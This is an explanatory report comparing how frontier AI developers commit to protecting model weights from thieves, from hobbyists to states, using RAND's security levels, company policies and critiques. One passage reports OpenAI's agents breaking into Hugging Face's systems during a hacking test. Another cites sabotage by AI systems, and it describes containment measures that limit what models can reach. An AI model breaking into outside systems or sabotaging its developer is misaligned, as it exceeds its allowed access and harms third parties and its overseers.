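# Outside assessments of AI developers' security commitments and the attackers they cover

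## What do outsiders compare when they judge a security commitment?

Companies that build large AI models publish commitments to protect those models from theft. People at think tanks, research groups and rating organisations have tried to assess these commitments. Much of their work concerns the models' weights and who might try to steal them, from hobbyists to foreign intelligence services.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by running vast amounts of data through thousands of processors, and the finished weights hold most of what the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and needs only computing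 power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

Theft also ends the developer's control. A company that serves a model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts, but it can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machines, and it cannot take the copy back. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. (If a developer has published a model's weights, there is no point in guarding its copies.) Weights are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets, such as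 design ideas that an engineer can memorize, because they run to terabytes, which makes copying easier to notice or block.

Developers make most of their promises about securing model weights in safety frameworks, published policies that state which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, required stronger security for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, companies began publishing such policies in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, and all except the Korean company Naver had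 included measures to secure weights. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

### Four objects of comparison

Outsiders may compare four things when they judge a security commitment, and each calls for different evidence. The first is attacker scope, meaning which attackers a company promises to stop and which it leaves out. The main evidence for this is the wording of the policy. The second is disclosure, meaning how much the company has told the public about its measures, tests and failures. The third is security in practice, which depends on how engineers have configured the servers and how staff behave. Outsiders seldom see either. The fourth is how much security the threat calls for. This depends on what the model can do and who would want it, so an assessor could judge it without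 knowing anything about the company's defences.

Calder, an invented developer, publishes a forty-page policy, lists the controls on its servers and reports the results of two outside tests, so it does very well on disclosure. Its scope is middling because it promises to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees but makes no promise about states. Its security in practice is weak because one of its research teams has left a copy of the weights on an old server with a shared password, and a competent criminal could take it within a week. Whether Calder's promise would suffice if it kept it depends on the model. The promise might be more than enough for a customer-service chatbot, but it would fall short for a model that can help design a pathogen and that a foreign intelligence service wants. A rater who marks the policy and an investigator who finds the old server would reach opposite verdicts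 on Calder, and both would be right because they are judging different things.

The example also depends on the difference between commitments, claims and practice, which are easy to confuse. A commitment is what a developer promises to do, a claim is what it says it has done, and practice is what it has actually done. Calder's written commitment to stop criminals stays the same whatever happens on the old server.

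Different assessors compare different things. Readers of company documents, such as METR, compare the wording of policies, focusing mainly on scope and disclosure. Graders turn such readings into scores, some of which are disclosure-based, meaning they give credit only for what a company has made public. Experts who estimate actual security try to judge which attackers a company could stop today, as the Substack essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* does for frontier developers as a group. Writers of standards set out what a developer would have to build to stop a given attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft requirements for stopping the most capable attackers.

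### RAND's attackers and defences

To compare a security commitment with an attacker, an assessor needs a way to describe attackers. Several assessors use the one RAND published in 2024. RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. With their help, the team sorted attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources and skill behind an operation.

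The team then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and going round that system altogether (by finding a less secure copy, as in Calder's case). The rest range more widely:

- attacks peculiar to AI, such as training an imitation on the model's own answers
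- access to data or networks that are hard to reach, for instance by picking up the signals that equipment leaks
- physical intrusion, from planted devices up to armed break-in
- attacks through suppliers of equipment or software
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

RAND found evidence that the vast majority of the attack methods had been used in practice. For some of the others, it relied on experts. Either most of them thought the method was new but likely, or several reported cases that had not been made public. Some methods are inexpensive, and RAND gives the example of a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

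Experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each tier, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score represented the chance that a single operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic defences. RAND used these scores to build five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the attacker tier of the same number. A protective measure usually first appears at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it blocks, though the team adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts. Eight vectors scored 1 for every tier up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company needs to guard against them only if it plans for states as well as criminals.

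The table gives the tiers as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extends the scheme from weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Each number is roughly the largest operation that the tier covers.

| Attacker tier | People and skill | Time and budget | Head start | Example attacker | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
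| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | None | A hobbyist hacker | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One person, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access to the target | A professional hacker working alone | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
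| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with far fewer resources | Several months, up to $1 million (for the outside group) | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, significant access to sensitive resources | A well-known criminal hacking group; a disgruntled employee | SL3: can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | One year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
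| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | One of the few operations that a leading cyber power ranks highest | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations |

OC3 awkwardly groups a ten-person criminal team with a single employee with a grudge, who may have almost no money or hacking skill but already has access. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap, and its SL3 includes the measures for both. A company that guards against outside criminals but neglects insiders has therefore done only part of what SL3 requires. SL2's threat model excludes insiders entirely, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's first author,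 writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that SL2 would hold off professional opportunists but not cybercrime syndicates or insiders.

Assessors can also mean two different things when they place a company at a level such as SL3. RAND defines each level by the attackers that a system can likely stop, and gives each level a benchmark, a list of measures that experts considered the minimum for stopping them. The SL3 benchmark includes software interfaces that make weights hard to copy, a programme against insider threats, tests by an elite outside team, and two independent layers of security. A company might put every measure in place and still fail to stop an OC3 attacker, or it might stop one by other means. RAND warns that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that deciding which real systems meet them is difficult and even controversial. Strength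 in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another, because many of the attack vectors are independent routes to the weights. For example, strong network security doesn't protect against a bribed technician.

RAND's security levels connect measures to the attackers those measures would probably stop. RAND states that the levels alone do not imply what security a developer ought to have. Someone who says that a certain model requires SL4 is adding a judgement about that model and who might attack it.

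### The line between SL4 and SL5

The top two levels both concern states, and writers call both "state-level", but they differ in how much effort a state puts into one target. SL4 covers routine state operations, which the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 times a year. SL5 covers the handful they give top priority. By the ceilings in the table, a top-priority operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of a routine one. It can also last for years and use techniques that public researchers have not yet discovered. The same intelligence service can therefore be an OC4 attacker to one company and an OC5 attacker to another, or to the same company a year later if the weights have become more valuable to it.

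RAND's defences change accordingly. At SL4, a developer isolates the storage of its weights, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and adopts confidential computing (processors that shield the weights even while the model runs). These measures sit within four independent layers of security. For SL5, RAND doubles the layers to eight and asks for protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence material. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection unless the model is in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

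The two definitions also differ in confidence. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most routine state operations, but only that one "could plausibly" claim an SL5 system can thwart most top-priority ones. Neither definition quantifies "most", which matters because states can try again. For example, if a system stopped 95 per cent of routine operations and faced twenty independent ones, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

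The experts behind the scheme also agreed much less about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels, so an outsider who places a company at either one is using the least settled part of the scale. The experts' views converged on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, and they argued over details at SL3. They disagreed in principle about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

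Loose wording makes commitments harder to compare. Thiergart and colleagues describe their goal, SL5, as "nation-state-level security", and Nevo uses a similar phrase for the threats that SL5 should meet. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by contrast, describes nation-states as the attackers that SL3 does not stop, so protection from states would begin at SL4. A developer that promised to withstand "state actors" could therefore mean either SL4 or SL5, and the attacker's budget differs by a factor of a hundred between the two.

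## Does any developer claim to protect its models from states?

In 2025, none of the developers whose policies outsiders have read closely claimed that it could stop a state that specifically targeted it. A few wrote that they wanted to be able to later. Anthropic went furthest by requiring itself to protect against states, and in February 2026 it changed that requirement into a recommendation for the whole industry.

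Two reviews of company documents support the finding for 2025. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, assessed that year how much trust the security plans of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each deserved. He added xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in a second post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. METR's survey covers twelve companies but mostly quotes their policies side by side without judging them. In August 2024, METR noted that every policy it then studied promised to secure weights against "increasingly sophisticated adversaries". The policies in its December 2025 edition are less uniform, and the passages METR quotes from four of the companies that promise to secure weights (OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA) name no particular kind of attacker.

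### Claims about present security

Anthropic gave the most exact answer. Its ASL-3 Security Standard, which it put into effect in May 2025, requires it to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's own scale, which does not match RAND's.) METR quotes the policy as covering hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. According to AI Lab Watch, which quotes the exceptions, the standard excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance through a new chain of attacks or a compromised insider. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks on zero-days (software flaws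 unknown to the software's maker). Some insiders are excluded too, although "internal employees" are on the list of attackers it covers.

Anthropic did claim some protection from states. The standard covers an intelligence agency that sends the same malicious email to thousands of firms, but not one that picks Anthropic as a target and builds an attack for it. Few operations on the scale of RAND's OC4 tier would be untargeted, so excluding targeted attacks by states removes nearly everything that separates SL4 from SL3. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) shortens this to protection against "non-state attackers", which leaves out both the state campaigns that Anthropic covers and the ten groups that it doesn't. Stein-Perlman thought the ASL-3 claim would be adequate for the models of 2025 if it was true, but doubted it mainly because of the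 insiders.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes attackers indirectly, by recommending a security level for each dangerous capability and defining the levels by reference to RAND's. According to METR's table, version 3.0 recommends SL2 for a model that gives significant help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, or that can manipulate people on a harmful scale. It recommends SL3 once a model has substantially sped up AI development, and SL4 once a model can do the work of any team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost. SL2, the level recommended for a model that helps with biological weapons, does not cover attacks by crime syndicates or states.

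In August 2025, DeepMind said that it had SL2 in place. Stein-Perlman called this "totally credible" but inadequate, because he thought the models of the time needed SL3. The claim was among the most modest he examined, and he found it the easiest to believe. He was more critical of the rest of the framework. AI Lab Watch found no details that would make the higher levels credible and no mechanism for holding the company to them, and DeepMind repeatedly describes the planned measures as recommendations.

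OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two tiers of dangerous capability, High and Critical. For High models, OpenAI requires security practices under six headings, including access management, supply-chain security and "defense in depth" (several layers of protection, in case one fails). It doesn't specify which attackers the practices should stop. AI Lab Watch found the headings reasonable but so vague that an outsider could hardly tell whether a company met them or how much security they would produce. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it treated both as models that might have dangerous biological capabilities and said that its safeguards had "sufficiently minimized" the risk, again without specifying the attackers. OpenAI therefore doesn't exclude states, but it also doesn't commit to stopping them or any other attacker, including amateurs.

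xAI's statement is a claim about practice. It says it has already implemented security sufficient to keep its critical model information from "a motivated non-state actor". Read literally, this goes further than Anthropic's claim on the non-state side, because xAI makes no exception for the best-resourced groups. Stein-Perlman called it "very implausible". Few technology companies are that secure, he argued, Google doesn't claim to be, and xAI offered no justification. He also pointed out that on the day xAI made the claim, the press reported that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. That is weak evidence about the weights, which a company may guard quite differently from chat logs, though it doesn't help xAI's case.

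METR's quotations cover three more large companies. For high-risk models, Microsoft promises measures "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is close to RAND's definition of SL3. For critical-risk models, it promises its "highest level" of safeguards and admits that the practices still need work. It expects the safeguards to include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. RAND places hardware limits of that kind at SL4, so Microsoft may well have states in mind, but the quoted passage doesn't mention them.

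Meta says it will narrow access to the weights from a core research team to "a small number of experts" as the risk rises. At the top tier it adds protection against hacking as far as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so the strength of the defence depends partly on what Meta thinks it can afford. Amazon lists controls from its cloud business, such as encrypted storage, hardware security tokens and confidential computing. RAND also places these controls at SL4, but its benchmark for that level contains many other measures, so these controls alone don't show that Amazon meets it.

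The law doesn't necessarily push companies to be more specific either. The clause of California's Senate Bill 53 that METR quotes requires large developers to describe their practices for securing unreleased weights against "internal or external parties". On its face, the clause allows a developer to do this without saying which parties.

### Why extremists are in scope and states are not

The companies concentrated on non-state thieves because of whom they thought their models might help. By August 2025, as Stein-Perlman recounts, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons. Their safety case therefore required filters to keep extremists from getting dangerous answers out of the hosted model, and security to keep them from stealing the weights and running the model without filters.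 On this reasoning, theft by a state is less pressing because a state can already employ weapons scientists to do the work the model would do.

Stein-Perlman objects that a state that stole the weights might not keep them to itself. It could sell them, publish them, or store them so carelessly that someone else steals them, and extremists could then get the model. He adds that the companies avoid discussing this. The strength of the objection depends on how often a state would let stolen weights get out, which he does not estimate. Still, a company that relies on keeping its weights from extremists needs some answer to it.

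The reasoning from biology also barely applies to models that can speed up AI research, which a state would want for itself. AI Lab Watch puts most weight on this capability. If a rival can steal such a model immediately, the developer cannot slow down for safety without being overtaken. Anthropic and DeepMind both tied their plans for dealing with states to this capability.

### Aims for later

In Version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic required "at minimum" the ASL-4 Security Standard for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. In a parenthesis, it said this standard "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". It also expected to need ASL-4 for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic had not yet written the standard, and it did not list any measures or indicate how much effort by a state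 the standard should withstand. Stein-Perlman treats ASL-4 as roughly RAND's SL5, but Anthropic's phrase would fit SL4 just as well.

AI Lab Watch concluded that the aim sounded great but, without more of a plan, was "not really credible or better than 'trust us'". Part of the reason was that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said AI would likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering by 2027, and Stein-Perlman saw no sign that the company would be able to resist states by then. It is fair to hold Anthropic to its own forecast. The argument is weaker on Anthropic's preparations, which Stein-Perlman himself called opaque. A company can do security work that it doesn't publish, so silence is only modest evidence that the work isn't happening.

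Stein-Perlman also wrote that Anthropic was the only company to say it wanted to protect against states. That is true of the four developers in his post if only explicit promises about states count. DeepMind is a partial exception because it recommends SL4, which is meant to stop routine state operations, for its most advanced threshold. But it adds that SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole", which is not a promise to implement it.

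Two smaller companies in METR's wider sample also mention state attackers in their policies. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promised to introduce security controls once its models proved proficient in one of the dangerous areas it tracks. These controls would make theft extremely difficult for "non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors", but Magic did not say when they would extend to states.

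G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, has four security levels of its own and names state-sponsored thieves from the second level up. At that level it wants theft by any malicious organisation, including state-sponsored ones, to be "highly unlikely". RAND's SL2 has the same number but is a much lower standard. G42's third and fourth levels are hard to tell apart, since it says both can resist concerted attempts with state support. On paper, G42 promised more than Anthropic did, and sooner. METR quotes G42's wording without assessing it. AI Lab Watch's objection to ASL-4 applies here too, because the quoted passages give a goal but don't explain how to reach it.

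The other two companies in Stein-Perlman's comparison had no aim of protecting their models from states. OpenAI said it would later define security for Critical models, and xAI's framework contained nothing about future security.

### The escape clauses

Even the written aims were conditional. Each of the three companies' policies has a passage, quoted by AI Lab Watch, that lets the company do less if its competitors do less.

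OpenAI's version has the most conditions. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to show that it is. These conditions would be difficult to meet for weight security, because OpenAI would have trouble showing that its defences were better than a rival's. As AI Lab Watch observes elsewhere in the same post, a company cannot simply demonstrate its level of security even when it wants to.

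DeepMind's clause is broader. Its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", and the quoted passage doesn't require DeepMind to announce a change. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and press the United States government to regulate. xAI has no such clause, as Stein-Perlman notes, but it had also made no promise about future security that such a clause could release it from.

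These clauses matter most for protection from states, where security costs most and a competitor gains most by going without it. AI Lab Watch expected companies to abandon such plans for this reason. It also worried that a model may reach a capability threshold before the company has built the defences that the threshold requires.

### What became of ASL-4

Anthropic never defined ASL-4. On 24 February 2026 it published Version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite, and explained why in an accompanying post (Anthropic, 2026). It had deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them later, but now thought that the strong measures it had sketched for them might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible as an example. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that tests of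 dangerous capability had proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic says it considered defining the higher levels so that compliance would be easy, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic chose this timing because it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), it had written two weeks earlier that it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. Only the upper threshold required ASL-4.

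Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates measures the company plans to carry out whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Protection from states is among the industry recommendations. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. It writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally, but it has separately committed to stay in line with them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

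Anthropic's own plan is more modest. It will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the weapons thresholds. For automated research, it will fund "moonshot" projects, meaning ambitious and perhaps unconventional research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers. This replaces a requirement to have protection from states with a plan to research it. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched the projects and set more detailed goals for them in a published roadmap, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

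The level has also become clearer, and perhaps lower. Anthropic says a developer of a model that automates research should show that theft, even by people "backed by top-tier states", would not make catastrophe significantly more likely. SL4 doesn't fully meet this standard, because a top-tier state could make this target its highest priority. Anthropic ties the requirement to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, so parties to such a regime would not have to count one another as threats. The range of attackers covered would therefore depend partly on who had joined, an idea absent from the 2025 wording.

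Under Version 2.2, Anthropic had committed to specifying the safeguards for a threshold before it trained or deployed any model that reached it. Although ASL-4 was vague, the company would have had to stop and write a standard for it or publicly invoke its escape clause. Version 3 removes that requirement, but its two columns come close to what AI Lab Watch asked of companies in 2025, which was to say what security would be appropriate if they had no competitors and to admit when they fell short. Anthropic has also promised to address the gap between the columns in its regular risk reports. I don't think dropping the old aim loses much security, since nobody outside the company could say what it required, but it was the only firm promise of state-level protection from any of the four developers Stein-Perlman compared. Much like DeepMind, Anthropic now treats SL4 as something the field should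 do together.

### GPT-6 Astra and the missing Critical standard

OpenAI's deferred promise came due in the summer of 2026. In the version of the Preparedness Framework that METR quotes, OpenAI said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. AI Lab Watch had considered the Critical thresholds for cyberattack and AI research "very high". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the cyber threshold. On 1 September, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached it. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

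*Path to Astra* contains no security standard for Critical models and does not identify who might steal the weights. OpenAI lists two pathways to severe harm that its safeguards must cover: malicious people might use the model, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody authorised. To counter malicious use, OpenAI relies on training the model to refuse, on classifiers that detect abuse, and on closer monitoring of risky accounts. A thief could run a stolen copy without the classifiers or the monitoring, and could retrain it to stop refusing.

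OpenAI has strengthened its protection of the weights. Its August announcement mentions "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and the internal deployment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights. OpenAI doesn't say which attackers these measures are meant to stop or which RAND security level they meet.

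Much of the other security work was meant to contain the model. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skill. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes security measures that "limit what AI systems can access or affect". They include stronger isolation for code that models write, networks cut off from the internet, fewer standing privileges for accounts, and constant testing against simulated attacks. Many would also hinder a human intruder, and OpenAI says the measures help protect its research environment against attacks. But it doesn't say how capable an intruder they should stop.

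The same post says that OpenAI "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before reaching Critical, so that update was still to come eleven days after the company said it could not rule that level out. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* judged the model's safeguards sufficient under the framework without mentioning a new version. A company has good reason to keep the details of its defences private, but naming the attackers it plans for reveals much less, as Anthropic showed in 2025. By OpenAI's account, Astra has capabilities that a foreign intelligence service would pay a great deal for.

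The table shows each company's position at the date given. The December 2025 entries are based on the policies that METR quotes in that month's edition.

| Company and date | Attackers covered | Attackers excluded | Stated aim concerning states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, untargeted state campaigns | State programmes that target it; about ten non-state groups with state-level resources; some insiders | ASL-4, against "state-level adversaries", required for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress |
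| Anthropic, July 2026 | ASL-3 protections, maintained or improved | Not restated in the table of thresholds | About SL4, recommended to the industry; research projects of its own |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Set by RAND level: SL2 for three thresholds, SL3 for one | None by name; SL2 and SL3 both leave out states | SL4 for fully automated AI research, for the field as a whole |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | None named | None named | None; a Critical standard to follow |
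| OpenAI, September 2026 (*Path to Astra*) | No weight thieves named | None named | None |
| xAI, December 2025 | "A motivated non-state actor" | States, by implication | None |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | None named | None by name; "highest level" of safeguards for critical-risk models |
| Meta, December 2025 | None named | None named | None |
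| Amazon, December 2025 | None named | None named | None |
| Magic, December 2025 | Non-state actors, once its models are proficient in a tracked danger | None named | "Eventually state-level actors" |
| G42, December 2025 | From its level 2: malicious individuals and organisations, including state-sponsored ones | None named | Its levels 3 and 4: concerted attempts with state support |

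## Which other attackers and targets do assessors say are left out?

Stein-Perlman doubted Anthropic's ASL-3 claim mainly because a footnote excludes some of the company's staff from the list of attackers. Other assessors have asked about research secrets, which a thief can use without obtaining the weights, and about developers' own AI models, some of which work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees.

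### Insiders who can reach the weights

In the footnote, Anthropic classifies insiders by their access, although the labels suggest skill. A "basic" insider has no permanent or temporary access to the systems that process model weights. A "sophisticated" insider has such access or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic promises robust controls against basic insiders, but the standard excludes sophisticated insiders and any insider who works for a state. A junior engineer with no hacking skill therefore counts as sophisticated if she can request temporary access to those systems.

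Before 14 May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so it covered an engineer with access who stole for money or out of resentment. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded such engineers too. Anthropic called this a minor revision in its log of policy changes. Later that month, it released Claude Opus 4 and declared the standard in force. RAND's SL3 covers insiders with that kind of access, such as a senior member of the research team.

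AI Lab Watch argued that the exception probably covers many employees. It also pointed out that outsiders can take over employees' accounts, which it regarded as the norm. Defences that would not stop an employee with access to the weights would probably not stop a criminal logged in as that employee. A company vulnerable to many of its insiders is therefore vulnerable to many outsiders, including the criminal gangs that ASL-3 is supposed to stop.

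Despite the exclusion, Anthropic is still committed to stopping those gangs, whichever route they take. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists compromising employees' devices, and even coercing employees, among the attacks the company planned for. AI Lab Watch objects that Anthropic can hardly keep this commitment if its defences don't have to withstand its own employees.

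The strength of the objection depends on how much access a stolen account gives. Under the system Anthropic describes, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A thief with only a stolen password should not be able to reach the weights, but a dishonest employee has the key, a plausible reason and colleagues who trust her. A hijacked account is therefore easier to defend against than its owner, a difference AI Lab Watch does not address in its short argument.

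The difference may be small in practice, because an outsider who controls an employee's computer gains much of her access once a colleague has approved her request. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. Its limits on how fast data can leave the secure systems would help against either kind of thief, because they apply no matter who is logged in. Anthropic expected these limits eventually to make it very hard for even an intruder deep inside its systems to copy the weights unnoticed, but in May 2025 it called them preliminary.

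### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic explained the exclusion in the policy's changelog, addressing each of the two capabilities that required ASL-3 security. For models that help people with basic training to make weapons, it feared that many people would get hold of an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft, so the "relatively small number" of employees who might be able to steal the model would not change the risk much. For models that can do the work of an entry-level researcher, it thought the main danger was sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which generally requires no theft.

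The argument about weapons doesn't resolve AI Lab Watch's concern. Anthropic considered how many employees might steal the model, without giving a figure, whereas AI Lab Watch was concerned with everyone who might take over an employee's account. A single thief could also give many people access to the model by publishing it. The comparison with jailbreaks depends on how well Anthropic's filters work. The company introduced new filters that same month to make universal jailbreaks much harder to find. The better those filters work, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from theft.

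The argument about automated research is reasonable for a model that has just reached the threshold. But Version 2.2 required nothing stronger than ASL-3 security until a model could compress two years of AI progress into one, and a competitor would have good reason to steal a model approaching that point. Anthropic's position was stronger for Claude Opus 4, the model it was about to release, because it had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection and was applying it as a precaution.

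AI Lab Watch also wrote that Anthropic had "presumably" added the exception because it was required to meet the standard and could not meet the old version. The timing is consistent with that motive, but Anthropic has never said this was the reason. A company about to declare its compliance with a standard will reread it closely, and may find a requirement it considers pointless as easily as one it can't meet. An outsider would need to know whether Anthropic's defences met the old version to tell which happened.

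### People at other companies

Later in 2025, the same footnote led to a dispute about people who don't work for Anthropic. Oliver Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the premise that Anthropic runs Claude in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights are there too. ASL-3 covers corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered such a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and would probably succeed. He concluded that Anthropic was breaking its own policy, though he did not think it was being especially reckless. He estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

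Two people from Anthropic replied. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applies ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it does everywhere else. Holden Karnofsky wrote that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy because the May revision had excluded sophisticated insiders. He took that term to include people at partner companies with authorised access, citing a definition of insider threats from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. He also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

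Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic understood "insider" that way. He and the people he consulted had assumed the exclusion covered 50 to 100 people, and he thought Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which data centre staff have whether or not they are authorised to see the weights.

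Habryka's reading of "insider" fits the document better, because Anthropic attached the footnote to the phrase "internal employees", which hardly describes an executive at Amazon. Karnofsky's reading has some support in Anthropic's May 2025 report, where the company requires partners that host its models to have "insider threat protections". Anthropic was evidently thinking of its partners' staff as possible insiders, although it was asking the partners to control that risk. Karnofsky's reading clears Anthropic of a breach, but it does so by enlarging the group that the standard excludes, which supports AI Lab Watch's premise that the exception covers many people.

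Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version, and that the episode had added to his doubts about such detailed commitments. He later advocated the 2026 rewrite of the policy. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay on the rewrite, he thought the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and preferred aspirational goals. The scope of ASL-3 still matters because the rewritten policy keeps ASL-3 as Anthropic's minimum for the weapons thresholds.

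### Research secrets

An employee who can't copy the weights may still remember how the company made them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights". An insight might be a better architecture, or a way to clean training data, improve a model after its main training, or run it more cheaply.

Such knowledge is valuable because it substitutes for computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were a year out of date would need about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) as much computing power to reach the same performance. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one working model immediately, a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on. But to benefit from it, the thief needs processors,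 data and skilled engineers, or a buyer who has them.

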